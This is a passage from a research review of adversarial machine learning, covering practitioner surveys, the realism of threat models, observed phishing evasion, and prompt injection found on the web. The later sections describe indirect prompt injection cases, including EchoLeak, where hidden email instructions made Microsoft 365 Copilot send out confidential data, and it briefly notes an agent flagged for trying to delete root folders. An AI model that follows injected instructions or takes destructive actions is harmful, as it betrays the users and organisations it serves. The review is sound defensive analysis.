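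Ignorance is a less plausible explanation for people who work with language models. The security staff whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed brought up prompt injection and data poisoning without being asked. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who build AI agents, systems that use tools and take several steps towards a goal with little supervision. Ten of them raised attacks on the tools and data that their agents can reach. The other 25 may also have known about such attacks, since the interviews focused on the risks that concerned each developer most. Not all of the ten were describing attackers. One described an agent that the company's cybersecurity team had flagged for "trying to find and delete root folder", which could easily be an accident. All 35 had already worked on the risks of their agents, so they were probably better informed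 than most developers.

### Does knowledge raise concern?

In their 2022 survey, Grosse and colleagues compared the 40 respondents who reported knowledge of attacks on machine learning with the 99 who did not. The first group rated the real attacks as significantly more relevant to their work, but not the invented one, which suggests that they were not simply more inclined to call everything relevant. They also reported more protective measures.

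But the two groups did not differ significantly in their general concern about attacks. Boenisch and colleagues similarly found almost no correlation (0.07, where 1 is a perfect correlation) between respondents' awareness scores and how important they thought it was to secure their models. About two-thirds called it important or very important, though some may have said so because they knew the survey's topic. If both results are right, people who know the attacks take particular ones more seriously without being more worried overall. Education might then have less effect on how much practitioners worry than on which attacks they worry about.

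Neither survey can show that knowledge causes concern. Grosse and colleagues compare this to the chicken-and-egg problem, since someone already worried about poisoning has a reason to read about it. A person's job could also explain both the knowledge and the concern. People try to beat malware detectors, so an engineer at a company that sells them learns about evasion at work and has good reason to call it relevant.

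The way participants were selected may have distorted the link between knowledge and concern in either direction. Nine people declined to take part after seeing the questionnaire because they felt they knew too little, had never dealt with the topic or thought it irrelevant to their field. If they had little knowledge and little concern, including them would have made the link look stronger. But recruiting in an online community for testing models against attacks may have brought in too many people who know and care about the subject, which would exaggerate the link.

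A smaller survey by Kakkad and colleagues adds little. They tested whether the backgrounds of 12 professionals were related to their concern about attacks. They found a relationship for education and work experience in security (p = 0.017 and 0.035), but not in machine learning (p = 0.101 and 0.056). With only 12 people, the difference between 0.035 and 0.056 means very little. They also ran six of these tests, and a common correction for six tests requires a p-value below about 0.008. Neither security result meets that threshold, though one of the two results for a background in privacy does.

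Telling people about the attacks and seeing whether they change their minds would give better evidence of cause and effect. Bieringer and colleagues did something like this when they showed participants examples of attacks near the end of each interview. Six of the 15 said they felt insecure about the subject when confronted with it, and five of those six had previously given it low priority or not mentioned it. Many asked about defences. Mink and colleagues' interviewees reacted less consistently. Some wanted to learn more after hearing a definition, but others still thought the subject had nothing to do with them.

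Kakkad and colleagues also gave 15 students two hacking exercises, one of which was to poison the training data of a bakery's chatbot. Afterwards, more of them disagreed with the statement that machine learning and security are unrelated than before. However, the students had volunteered as security enthusiasts, and the study had no comparison group.

Hearing about an attack therefore probably makes some practitioners more concerned, at least for a while. People may also express concern because a security researcher is present. A proper test would train a randomly chosen half of a group of engineers and compare the two halves' priorities several months later, which none of these studies did.

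### Reasons for dismissing an attack

Whether practitioners should be more concerned depends on why they were unconcerned. Grosse and colleagues asked respondents to explain their ratings, and two researchers sorted the explanations. The table gives the most common reasons for calling an attack irrelevant. A dash means the reason was not among the common ones for that attack.

| Reason | Poisoning | Evasion | Membership inference | Model stealing |
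|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers can't reach the data or query the model | 14 | 11 | 3 | 7 |
| The attack doesn't fit the use case | 9 | 10 | 10 | 13 |
| Nobody would have the motive | 8 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Human checks or other defences are in place | 10 | 4 | – | – |
| The data is not sensitive | – | – | 9 | – |
| The attack is hard to carry out | 3 | 3 | – | 4 |

Most of these reasons belong in a threat model. One respondent trained models on data from clinical studies that their own organisation ran, so an outsider had little chance to interfere. Another used public training data, so an attacker would gain nothing by discovering that a record was in the training set. Others replaced their models so often that a stolen copy would soon be worthless. Most respondents reported no knowledge of adversarial machine learning, but after reading a two-sentence description, many could name something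 an attacker would need and explain why their own system did not provide it.

A sensible reason can still be false, and the survey included no way to check them. An engineer at the bank might sincerely write that no outsider has access to the training data. Outsiders can't open the database, but the gang's payments are added to it every day, and a clerk at the bank can change the labels. The 11 replies stating that attackers have no access to test data, meaning the inputs a model receives in use, deserve more suspicion. That reason is sound for a model that reads only a company's internal records, but not for a public service, whose users supply the inputs. One respondent dismissed evasion by listing measures such as access controls and encryption, which protect stored data but don't stop a customer from submitting a misleading input.

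Some practitioners were clearly confused about evasion. Of the 49 who called it irrelevant, five gave arguments about training data, such as that it "is usually high quality", although evasion happens after training. The true share is probably higher, since a one-line reply leaves little room for such a mistake to show. Others called evasion relevant but did not regard it as a security problem, and one suggested it might be "a case of overfitting", in which a model has learned its training examples too closely.

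Some respondents were also highly concerned about the invented attack. Tampered training data can't delete a model by itself, though a malicious file could conceivably exploit a bug in the software that reads it. These respondents may have been cautious about an unfamiliar danger rather than confused. Either way, their ratings weaken the blind-spot argument, because they show that describing an attack can cause concern even when the attack isn't real.

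The longer interviews by Mink and colleagues uncovered more serious mistakes. One participant, whose company let clients use its models over the internet, thought that an attacker would have to get deep into the company's servers to use adversarial examples, but an attacker can sometimes construct them with only a client's access. Another participant worked on models for a bank whose clients could submit inputs and see the outputs, and he relied on the bank's security team to stop any attack. The team might well keep intruders out, but that would not stop a dishonest client who has permission to query the model.

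Both men were wrong about what an attacker could do, so this was a bad reason to give the attack low priority. The low priority may still have been right, because it also depends on whether any client has a motive to attack and how much damage an attack would do.

None of these studies compared practitioners' concern with a measured rate of attacks, so none tested whether practitioners are less concerned than they should be. Some evidence suggests that concern already follows risk to a degree. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, people at IT security companies, who have more reason than most to expect attackers, gave several attacks higher ratings. Respondents who thought their systems were likely to be attacked in the next 12 months were also more concerned about poisoning and evasion. But those who had already seen someone get around one of their AI systems were not significantly more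 concerned about any attack.

### Attacks that nobody would notice

One participant in the study by Bieringer and colleagues worked on a product that let users upload images. He recognised that some people might try to get around the system, but said, "we have not observed that much yet. So it's not really a concern". But a company that does not look for attacks will not observe many. None of the participants in the study by Mink and colleagues monitored their models for attacks, and Siva Kumar and colleagues found that security engineers mostly could not detect such attacks.

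How much a quiet year should reassure a company depends on its chance of noticing an attack. Suppose a company starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that someone attacked its model last year, and then finds that nobody reported anything. If its monitoring would have caught 90% of attacks, the probability falls to

0.2 × 0.1 ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4%

If it would have noticed only 5% of attacks, the probability falls to

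0.2 × 0.95 ÷ (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8) ≈ 19.2%

In the second case, the quiet year is almost no evidence, so the estimate should stay at about 20%. The company's lack of monitoring is not a reason to raise it. The reply undermines one reason for dismissing an attack but doesn't give a reason to believe in it.

Lack of monitoring also hides some attacks more than others. Even without special monitoring, a bank will eventually notice successful payment fraud, because customers complain and money goes missing. Mink and colleagues point out that ordinary performance checks may reveal poisoning that makes a model much less accurate, and that attacks requiring many queries also leave traces. A few well-chosen adversarial examples might leave none. Membership inference could also go unnoticed for years, since the attacker's queries may look normal and the model keeps working. Lack of monitoring matters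 much less when a company dismisses an attack because of how it built the system. For example, if nobody outside can query a model, the company can rule out outsiders stealing it through queries without any attack statistics.

In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, respondents who knew about adversarial machine learning did not report significantly more incidents than the rest. If many attacks were going unnoticed, one might expect these respondents to report more, since they know what to look for. The result is weak evidence against many unnoticed attacks, because only 24 of the 139 respondents reported any incident, and people who know about an attack may still lack the tools to detect it.

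### Ignorance, priorities and responsibility

The interviews and surveys show ignorance of attacks among data scientists and engineers, especially before language models spread, but they also show that some people know about an attack and still give it low priority. Participants told Mink and colleagues that deadlines left no time for defences and that the necessary specialists would cost too much. The defence contractor estimated that a company would need three or four experts, at a total cost of millions of dollars a year. One participant said that a bank would not accept a less accurate model because it would lose money. Raff and colleagues include the same costs in their argument against robust models, and teaching practitioners about evasion would not reduce them.

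Low priority can also mean that nobody has assessed the risk. Four of the 15 participants in the study by Bieringer and colleagues treated attacks on machine learning as someone else's responsibility, such as another team's. Several of Mink and colleagues' interviewees said much the same, and one called protecting the model the job of "the security programmer". The security analysts in the Microsoft interviews trusted the makers of the libraries, and one organisation that rented its machine learning expected the provider to make it robust. If a company's staff hold all these beliefs, the engineers leave the problem to the security team, which leaves it to a supplier that may know nothing about how the company uses the model. The company then spends nothing on defending against attacks, just as it would if it had assessed the risk and found it small. Teaching one engineer about an attack may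 not help unless somebody also has the job of dealing with it.

Developers of AI agents seem to be held back mainly by a lack of good controls, rather than by ignorance or indifference. Lee and colleagues asked each of the IBM developers to rank five risks that the developer had already called relevant. The developers gave priority to risks that threatened the agent's performance, customers' willingness to use it or compliance with regulations. They also considered how hard a risk would be to reduce, so a low rank could mean that they saw no good remedy. The available controls were immature, and many made the agent less useful by restricting what it could do. The developers also lacked reliable ways to test whether a control had worked. A defence that leaves the agent useful would help these developers more than another warning about the attack.

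## Are academic threat models unrealistic?

Practitioners would have good reason to ignore attack papers if the attackers in them bore little resemblance to real ones. The case for this view has three premises:

1. Papers give attackers access that real attackers rarely have, such as a copy of the model.
2. Papers limit attackers in ways that real attackers are not limited, for example by allowing only tiny changes to an input.
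3. Papers attack a model, whereas real attackers face a whole system.

If all three are true, published attacks and defences are poor evidence about the risk to a company.

An unrealistic threat model can overstate or understate the danger, depending on whether it makes the attacker too strong or too weak. Suppose a paper gives the attacker a copy of a bank's fraud classifier. If the attack succeeds, real fraudsters without the copy might still fail, but a defence that stops this attacker should also stop them. Now suppose a paper lets the attacker change each feature of a payment by at most 0.1, when real fraudsters can change it by 0.3. An attack that succeeds within the smaller limit should also work for them, but a defence that holds at 0.1 may fail at 0.3.

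### What outsiders can reach

The best evidence on access is a survey that Grosse and colleagues ran between April and July 2023. They asked 271 AI practitioners who could access their training data, their model, and its inputs and outputs, and compared the answers with the access that six well-studied attacks require.

| Attack | What an outsider needs | Respondents who gave outsiders this access |
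|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | The training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor | The training data, and the ability to submit inputs | 4.7% |
| White-box evasion | The model, and the ability to submit inputs | 4.1% |
| Black-box evasion | The ability to submit inputs | 34.6% |
| Model stealing | The ability to submit inputs and see outputs | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | The ability to submit inputs and see outputs | 37.3% |
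| Attribute inference (working out general properties of the training data) | The model's parameters | 4.8% |

The survey supports the first premise for white-box attacks. If the sample were random, 4.1% would mean a true figure between 2% and 7%. Most respondents (71.6%) also kept their training data closed to outsiders. But about a third gave outsiders enough access for black-box evasion, so that threat model is fairly common in practice. The percentages are slightly low because they count people who skipped a question as giving no access.

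Poisoning papers assume that attackers can alter a large share of the training data. In a review of 16 such papers, 13 altered between 10% and 30% of the data and the other three altered more. Of 32 backdoor papers, 20 fell in the same range and the rest altered less than 10%. Grosse and colleagues compared this with how much training data their respondents took from public sources, where an outsider might tamper with it. About 30% of respondents took none and 20% took less than 10%. The researchers estimated that at most 10.7% took between 10% and 30%, making the range that papers study most the least common in practice.

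That comparison is weaker evidence against the threat models than it seems. An attack that alters 20% of the data is possible in principle at any company that takes at least 20% of its data from public sources, and up to 30% of respondents took more than 30%. The attacker's bigger problem is that the public share is only an upper limit on how much they can alter. A company might collect 40% of its images from the web, but hardly anyone controls more than a tiny part of the web.

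Papers and practice also differ in how many queries an attacker can send.

| Queries | Black-box evasion papers that need this many | Model-stealing papers that need this many | Respondents who allow this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 2 | 5 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 9 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 16 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | – | 10 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | – | – | 15.6% |
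| Total papers | 11 | 40 | |

None of these attacks needs unlimited queries, although the original table makes it look as though most do, because it prints the totals of 11 and 40 in that row. Respondents tended to allow attackers either very few queries or an unlimited number, while most papers fall in between. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers are too generous to the attacker.

But an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works wherever the owner allows more, as 24.1% of respondents do (7.4 + 1.1 + 15.6). Reducing the requirement to under 100 queries would raise the share to between 29% and 44%. This would be a useful improvement, but the attack is already possible against some systems.

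In the survey, neither general security knowledge nor knowledge of AI security predicted whether outsiders could reach the data, the model or its outputs, or how many queries they could send. Grosse and colleagues suggest that access depends on the business model, the application or the industry. A translation service, for example, has to accept text from strangers, however much its engineers know about evasion. The test was strict because the team corrected for 56 comparisons, and it would have missed a correlation much weaker than 0.2.

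### Who the survey leaves out

The percentages reflect what respondents believed about outsiders' access, which the survey could not verify. Because clients counted as insiders, the bank could truthfully report that no outsider can query its classifier, even though a fraudster can open an account and query it. The figures also leave out a clerk who relabels payments, because the clerk is an insider too.

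Among the respondents who kept their final training data closed, at least 42% had taken some of it from public sources, and 10% had taken more than three-quarters of it from them. Nearly half of all respondents fine-tuned models made by someone else, that is, trained those models further on their own data. An attacker who plants a backdoor in the original model doesn't need access to the company's data.

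All six attacks remained possible for some respondents. Counting respondents also does not measure risk, since one public model with millions of users may matter more than a hundred closed ones.

An attacker who can't get the target model can train a substitute, find inputs that fool it and hope they fool the target too. Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, tested how well this works when the attacker guesses wrong about the target. They collected photographs from both Google and Bing for three simple tasks, such as telling cats from dogs. They ran about 13,000 tests, varying the image source, the type of neural network and the balance between the two classes.

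Attacks succeeded much less often when the attacker and the victim used different types of network. In about a quarter of the comparisons, crude edits such as blurring the image or covering part of it with a black square worked better than computer-optimised attacks, mostly when the networks differed. But on the hardest task, when one class made up only 20% of the victim's training data, the strongest attack could reliably disguise members of the rare class as the common one. This should worry the bank, because fraud is rare and a fraudster needs to make it look like an honest payment, which is common, though the experiment covered only images.

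### Tiny changes

Most research on image classifiers requires the attacker to make changes too small for a person to notice. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need to do this and could not find a convincing one. They identified well over fifty papers on defences in which the attacker receives a randomly chosen image and may alter each copy only slightly. The attackers they could think of faced other constraints:

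- Someone illegally streaming a boxing match has to keep it watchable, but the viewers will put up with odd cropping.
- A spammer has to deliver an advertisement, but can write it from scratch.
- A banned visitor trying to get past face recognition has to look like an ordinary person to the guards, but can look like anyone.
- A thief unlocking a stolen phone can show the camera anything at all.

The usual motivating example is a stop sign subtly altered so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that someone who wants to cause a crash can knock the sign over or put a bag on it. This takes no knowledge of machine learning and works even if the model reads every visible sign correctly. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the car's designers have to handle missing signs anyway.

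An attacker may not need to change the input at all. In what Gilmer and colleagues call a test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. If a defence against tiny changes raises the model's error rate on ordinary inputs from 5% to 10%, this attacker needs an average of 10 tries instead of 20. Many of the defences that Gilmer and colleagues reviewed raised this error rate.

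They also tested what was then the best defence of its kind, a model that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist small changes to images of handwritten digits. When they altered only the background and left the digit readable, the model failed every time. Drawing random lines across the image, which requires no knowledge of the model, fooled it after a median of six attempts.

These results are a serious problem for defence papers but a smaller one for attack papers, because an attacker who can succeed with an invisible change can usually succeed with a visible one. Gilmer and colleagues direct their criticism at defences.

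One of the co-authors, Ian Goodfellow, whose 2014 paper introduced the one-step gradient attack, disagreed with part of the argument, and the paper prints his view separately. He argued that the number of errors a model makes matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. Inputs produced by a gradient attack may be extremely rare among all possible inputs, yet an attacker can generate one whenever it is useful. Designers should therefore weigh ordinary accuracy against accuracy under attack according to how often they expect attackers to be present. In one comparison, a robust model was worth using only if attackers would be present at least 7.1% of the time. Raff and colleagues later based their case against robust models on the same trade-off.

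### What a certificate promises

Certified robustness avoids one weakness of these defences, because the proof covers every attack within the stated size. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that it still doesn't make a model secure. A certificate shows how far an input is from the nearest one the model would classify differently, but not whether the model's answer is right or whether someone has already tampered with the input.

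The bank's three-feature classifier illustrates the problem. The thief's original payment scored 0.5, and the bank could certify that no change smaller than 0.083 per feature would unblock it. Suppose the thief changes the features to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.0. The score becomes

2 × 0.3 − 3 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.0 = −0.6

and the payment goes through. The bank can now certify that no change smaller than 0.6 ÷ 6 = 0.1 per feature would block it. The certificate is valid, and it is larger than the one for the original payment, but what it certifies is a successful fraud.

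This doesn't undermine the published certification results. When Cohen and colleagues reported certifying 49% of ImageNet images, they counted only images that the model also classified correctly. They could do this because they had the correct labels. A bank deciding whether to approve a payment doesn't have the correct label, so it can't check whether a certified prediction is right.

A certificate also depends on how one measures the size of a change. The randomised-smoothing example earlier had a radius of 0.64 in straight-line distance, enough to cover a change of 163 (on the scale of 0 to 255) to a single colour value. If the attacker instead changes all 150,000 values in a photograph equally, the certificate covers a change to each of only

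163 ÷ √150,000 ≈ 0.42

which is less than the smallest step an ordinary image file can store. An attacker who moves every value by one step is outside the guarantee, though such an attack may still fail. Shifting the whole picture sideways by a pixel is also barely visible, but Gilmer and colleagues note that it counts as a large change by any of the usual measures.

Cullen and colleagues conclude that certificates may offer "more security theater than actual security". They accept that partial protection is better than none, but fear that the word "guarantee" will make companies neglect other defences. They also warn that an attacker who sees the certificates learns where not to search. The mathematical points are sound, but the prediction that companies will become complacent is untested. By the paper's own account, certification is still far from ready for deployment, so few companies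 can be relying on it yet.

### Intrusion detection

Research on network intrusion detection, where software watches traffic for signs of an attack, clearly illustrates the first premise. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) goes through what an attacker would need, step by step. Only the network's administrators see the alerts, so an outsider can't query the model and learn from its outputs. In many papers, the attacker can edit the features that the model reads, such as the length of the longest packet, but a real attacker can only send packets.

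Packets are much harder to alter than pixels. A longer connection can't also have shorter gaps between packets in both directions. Some features describe the victim's replies, which the attacker doesn't control. If the attacker falsifies a length in a packet's header, the receiving machine discards the packet, and changing the content may break the malicious command it carries. Papers that ignore these constraints assume a freedom that no real attacker has. Gilmer and colleagues found the opposite fault in work on images.

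elShehaby and Matrawy found three published attacks that they considered close to practical, each with a catch:

- Adding random padding to packets requires no knowledge of the model, but can make the traffic easier to detect.
- Watching response times and processor use gives indirect feedback, but these signals also change with the load on the network, and the attacker has to stay connected for a long time.
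- Training a substitute on intercepted traffic avoids queries altogether, but the published version assumed that the attacker had half of the target's training data.

They also tested what happens if the defender retrains the model every day. Gradient attacks were very damaging on the day the attacker copied the model. A day later, all three types of model were more than 90% accurate against attacks based on the old copy, even though the retraining had included no adversarial examples. The experiment covered only three days of traffic in a data set from 2018, so it can't show how quickly knowledge of a real system would become outdated.

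In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), elShehaby and Matrawy again call gradient attacks impractical against these systems, but they give their attacker full access to the model because a defence that works against such an attacker should also work against a weaker one. Across about 2,200 configurations, small networks with fewer features were harder to attack. At the largest change tested, attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time against a network with one hidden layer and 30 features, compared with more than half the time against deeper, adversarially trained networks.

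Full access makes this a demanding test only if the attack uses that access well. The two researchers attribute their result partly to ReLU, a common component whose derivative is zero for negative inputs, which hides the gradient from the attacker. The inputs that fool the model still exist, and an attacker who searches without gradients might find them. The study didn't test such an attacker. According to Gilmer and colleagues, later work showed that 18 defences were weaker than their inventors had reported.

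The survey by Grosse and colleagues suggests that experiments on photographs exaggerate the danger for some companies. More than half of the respondents worked with only 10 to 1,000 features, which gives an attacker far fewer small changes to combine than a photograph does.

### What is in the box?

The rarity of white-box attacks depends partly on the definition of "white-box". Apruzzese and colleagues collected definitions from papers on evasion and found that they conflict. Co and others require a white-box attacker to know the model's architecture, parameters and training data. Shan and others use the term for an attacker who has the model but not the training data, while Hui and others call nearly the same attacker gray-box. In the 2023 survey, 4.1% of respondents gave outsiders enough access for white-box evasion in Shan's sense. Only 1.8% gave them everything Co's definition requires,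 including the training data.

The meaning of "black-box" varies even more. In one paper the attacker knows nothing about the model and has no similar data, but in another the attacker has models trained for the same task. Suya and others write in a single sentence that their attacker has no access to the target model and has "API access" to it, meaning the attacker can send it queries. Success rates for two black-box attacks may therefore be for attackers with very different knowledge and access.

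Authors also differ on whether "white-box" and "black-box" describe access to the model or to the whole system. An attacker who knows every parameter of the bank's classifier but not how the bank prepares the data has full knowledge of the model but only partial knowledge of the system. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend dropping these terms and stating what the attacker knows about each component, and whether "access" means reading it or changing it. They do not object to research on attackers with perfect knowledge.

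An attack's success against a model can overstate or understate the danger to the system that uses it. Suppose an attack gets 90% of fraudulent payments past a bank's classifier, but the bank's other checks independently stop 80% of them. Only 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of the payments get through. But some attacks work even when the model is right. Researchers have hidden one picture inside another so that it appears only when the system shrinks the image, and the model then correctly identifies the hidden picture. Other researchers stopped real self-driving cars by projecting a human figure, because the cars' makers had designed them to brake for anything shaped like a person. Apruzzese and colleagues found a growing number of papers with such attacks, so the third premise is becoming less true, although few of the papers they reviewed included experiments on real systems.

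### Open-weight models, hosted models and agents

The 2023 survey excluded people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so its percentages don't apply to language models. Whether each premise holds for a product in use in 2026 depends on how that product works.

The objection about access mostly fails for open-weight models, because anyone can download their parameters. An attacker can compute gradients and run unlimited queries on their own hardware without anyone noticing. Apruzzese and colleagues observed in 2022 that full knowledge of a system is easy to get when the system is public. A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model keeps its own version private, but the attacker still knows the architecture, which mattered a great deal in the image experiments by Alecci and colleagues.

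Attackers can't compute the gradients of a hosted model, which customers use over the internet, so the objection holds for gradients. It doesn't hold for queries, because anyone with an account can try one jailbreak after another until the provider notices and closes the account. An attacker can also develop a prompt on an open-weight model and then try it on the hosted one, though it may not work there.

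Attacking an agent can take even less access. The fraudster with the booby-trapped invoice only has to get the bank's assistant to read it. But the fraudster may never see how the assistant responds, so an experiment that lets the attacker read every response and revise the text assumes too much access, unless the fraudster can test the text on a similar assistant.

The objection about tiny changes hardly applies to language models. Someone writing a jailbreak can type anything that works, including gibberish, because they have no third person to deceive. But if a customer or a filter reads the invoice before the assistant does, the attacker faces roughly the same constraint as the banned visitor, who can adopt any appearance that doesn't arouse suspicion.

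The difference between a model and a system matters most for agents. An experiment might find that a model obeys 60% of injected instructions, but a bank's loss depends on what its assistant is allowed to do and whether a person approves the transfer. Most of the recent attacks that Iyer and colleagues collected still aimed to bypass safety training rather than hijack systems and tools. An attacker who wants forbidden text has mostly succeeded once the model produces it, but one who wants money still has to get the assistant to transfer it.

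## What attackers have been observed to do

To check threat models against what real attackers do, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database in August 2022, when this public collection held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. Searching for "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. An attack appears in the database only if somebody notices it and writes about it, so the team also examined systems that face attackers every day.

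### Spam and phishing

Bots constantly probe Facebook, and most of the abuse there comes from fake or stolen accounts. A spammer who posted thousands of slightly different images to find gaps in the content model would behave like a bot, so the first of Facebook's four layers would probably stop the attempt before most of the images reached the model.

A spammer who avoided this would still get confusing feedback. Facebook may ban the account, remove the post, show a puzzle meant to stop bots, or wait. It may also treat the same post differently on two occasions, for reasons the spammer can't influence. Many black-box attacks in the literature need a clear answer to each query, and Facebook doesn't give one. But this case study describes defences and doesn't count attacks, so it can't show how often spammers try to fool the content model.

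The team's study of phishing pages, which imitate a real company's website to steal passwords, includes counts from a detector sold by a security company. The detector uses several image classifiers, including one that recognises logos and another that looks for login forms. It passes pages it is uncertain about to a human analyst. In July 2022 it processed hundreds of thousands of pages and was uncertain about 9,174 of them.

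Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these uncertain pages, stopping when they had found 100 that looked like deliberate attempts at evasion. The other pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data, for example because a company had a new logo. The table shows the tactics used on the 100 evasive pages. The counts add up to 147 because some pages used several tactics.

| Tactic | Pages |
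|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| A different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several forms or images, overlaid or in a grid | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised login wording | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

Anyone with an image editor can make these changes, and phishers have used similar tricks against text-recognition software for decades. These changes also exceed the usual limit in image research, which is that a person shouldn't notice the alteration, because people can see when a logo is cropped or missing. This supports the objection to the research focus on tiny changes.

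The 100 pages are weaker evidence about how often attackers use gradients, because the researchers looked only at pages that made the detector uncertain, meaning attacks that partly succeeded. If a page had fooled the detector completely, the detector would have confidently passed it as harmless and no analyst would have received it. A good gradient-based attack is designed to produce this result.

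Apruzzese and colleagues also analysed a 2021 contest in evading phishing detectors. This was a test with volunteers, but it shows how much human effort an attack takes. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same in a browser but scored below 0.1 on all seven detectors. Four teams succeeded, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries, and the organisers ranked them by query count.

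The winners used the fewest queries, but they were two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, and they sent their last submission on day 42, the final day. The entrant who used 608 queries worked alone and finished on day 12. The winners had first planned to copy the detectors and practise on the copies, which takes many queries. When they saw that the leader had used only a few hundred, they instead used their own expertise to alter the pages' code.

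The 42 days overstate the winners' work, because they spent part of that time waiting to see how others did. Even so, a criminal who needs to get a batch of pages online quickly would probably prefer the 12-day method. The team with 9,982 queries seems to have automated most of its attack, which might take the least effort of all against a company that doesn't limit queries. Papers that report only the number of queries leave out most of these differences in time and effort.

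### What practitioners had seen

In their 2022 survey, Grosse and colleagues asked whether respondents had ever encountered a circumvention of their AI-based systems, and asked for a short description of what happened. Of the 139 respondents, 24 (17.3%) had encountered at least one, and eight of those had encountered more than four.

| What the reply described | Replies |
|---|---|
| Nothing specific enough to classify | 9 |
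| Data breach | 6 |
| Other conventional attack, such as stolen computing power | 4 |
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |

Some of the five replies about attacks on machine learning may not describe actual attacks. Two of the three evasion cases were image-recognition errors in self-driving cars, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. In the third, job seekers sent a recruitment system large numbers of applications to find out what worked.

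One respondent who reported poisoning said only that someone had retrained systems to give false outputs. The other said that employees of a partner company who label training data feel threatened by automation and "either stall or sabotage the labeling effort". These employees don't need to break in or know any mathematics, because their job already gives them access to the data. Such an attack fits practitioners' concern about poisoned data, but it is very different from the attacks in poisoning papers where an outsider controls a tenth or more of the training set.

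Data breaches and other conventional attacks account for ten replies, twice as many as attacks on machine learning. Conventional attacks also outnumbered attacks on machine learning in the survey's open question about security challenges, although the nine vague replies could reverse the order here. The survey also includes at least one more case outside this count, which a respondent mistakenly gave as a reason membership inference was relevant. In this case of evasion by trial and error, users tried out different comments to learn what triggered the company's spam and abuse filters, then shared the results with each other.

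### Prompt injection on the open web

Anyone can put instructions for AI systems on a web page. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari et al., 2026) reports a search of 1.2 billion addresses in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of such instructions. Excluding tutorials and news articles about the subject, the search found 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Those pages came from 285 of the 24.8 million hosts in the sample. Cases from two services that scan internet-connected machines brought the total to 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts.

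| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it produce garbage | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal data or copyrighted content | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Finding out whether a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 |

One injection can have several purposes, so the rows add up to more than the total. Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive, which is debatable. Site operators placed 78% of all injections on their own sites, and the most common wording is an instruction for the AI system to return random numbers. An owner who does this may just be trying to spoil the data of a company that copies the site without permission. Much of what the study measured seems to be a dispute between website owners and AI crawler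 operators.

Few injections resemble the attack on the bank's assistant. Of the 13 aimed at data, nine targeted the system prompt and four targeted other secrets. Another 157 were written to make the AI system run a command, such as one that deletes a database. Attempts to gain an advantage were more common, and 48 of them were meant to make hiring software favour a job candidate.

Most of these injections would also fail. The researchers tested 100 of them by asking 13 language models to summarise the pages, each supplied in four formats. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 8%, when small models received a page as plain text, which removes the signs that the instruction was hidden from human readers. In six runs a model pointed out the injection and followed it anyway. But summarising is an easy test, and an agent with tools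 might do better or worse depending on its permissions and safeguards.

Google searched the same archive and published similar findings in April 2026. Its security staff found pranks, attempts to promote websites in AI answers, instructions meant to improve summaries, and attempts to keep AI agents away. A few injections were meant to steal data, but they were crude, and one was clearly a website author's experiment. The staff saw little use of the more advanced techniques researchers had published in 2025.

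Malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no absolute numbers, so the increase could be anywhere from a handful of pages to thousands. Its staff expect attacks to become more common and more sophisticated because AI agents can now do more for whoever controls them. In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools to use against agents, which shows interest in such attacks but is not yet evidence that anyone has been harmed by them.

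Both searches covered only public pages. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and anything behind a login, and it contains no private emails or invoices, where an attacker would hide instructions for a particular company's assistant. A website can also show an injection to AI agents and a harmless page to everyone else. The low counts are therefore good evidence that criminals had not yet filled the public web with data-stealing instructions, but they provide little evidence about targeted attacks.

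### Flaws found by researchers

The best-known prompt injection against a company's assistant had no known victims. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's emails and files. An outsider could send the employee an email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and send confidential data to the outsider, without the employee clicking on anything.

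Researchers at Aim Security found the EchoLeak flaw in January 2025 and told Microsoft privately. Microsoft finished fixing it in May, and the flaw became public in June. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind. It did work against a real product, but researchers carried it out.

EchoLeak still gives practitioners reason to fear prompt injection, because the attack required little access. The attacker could not query the victim's Copilot or see its answers, and only had to know an employee's email address. The attack would also have leaked data, which is practitioners' other main fear.

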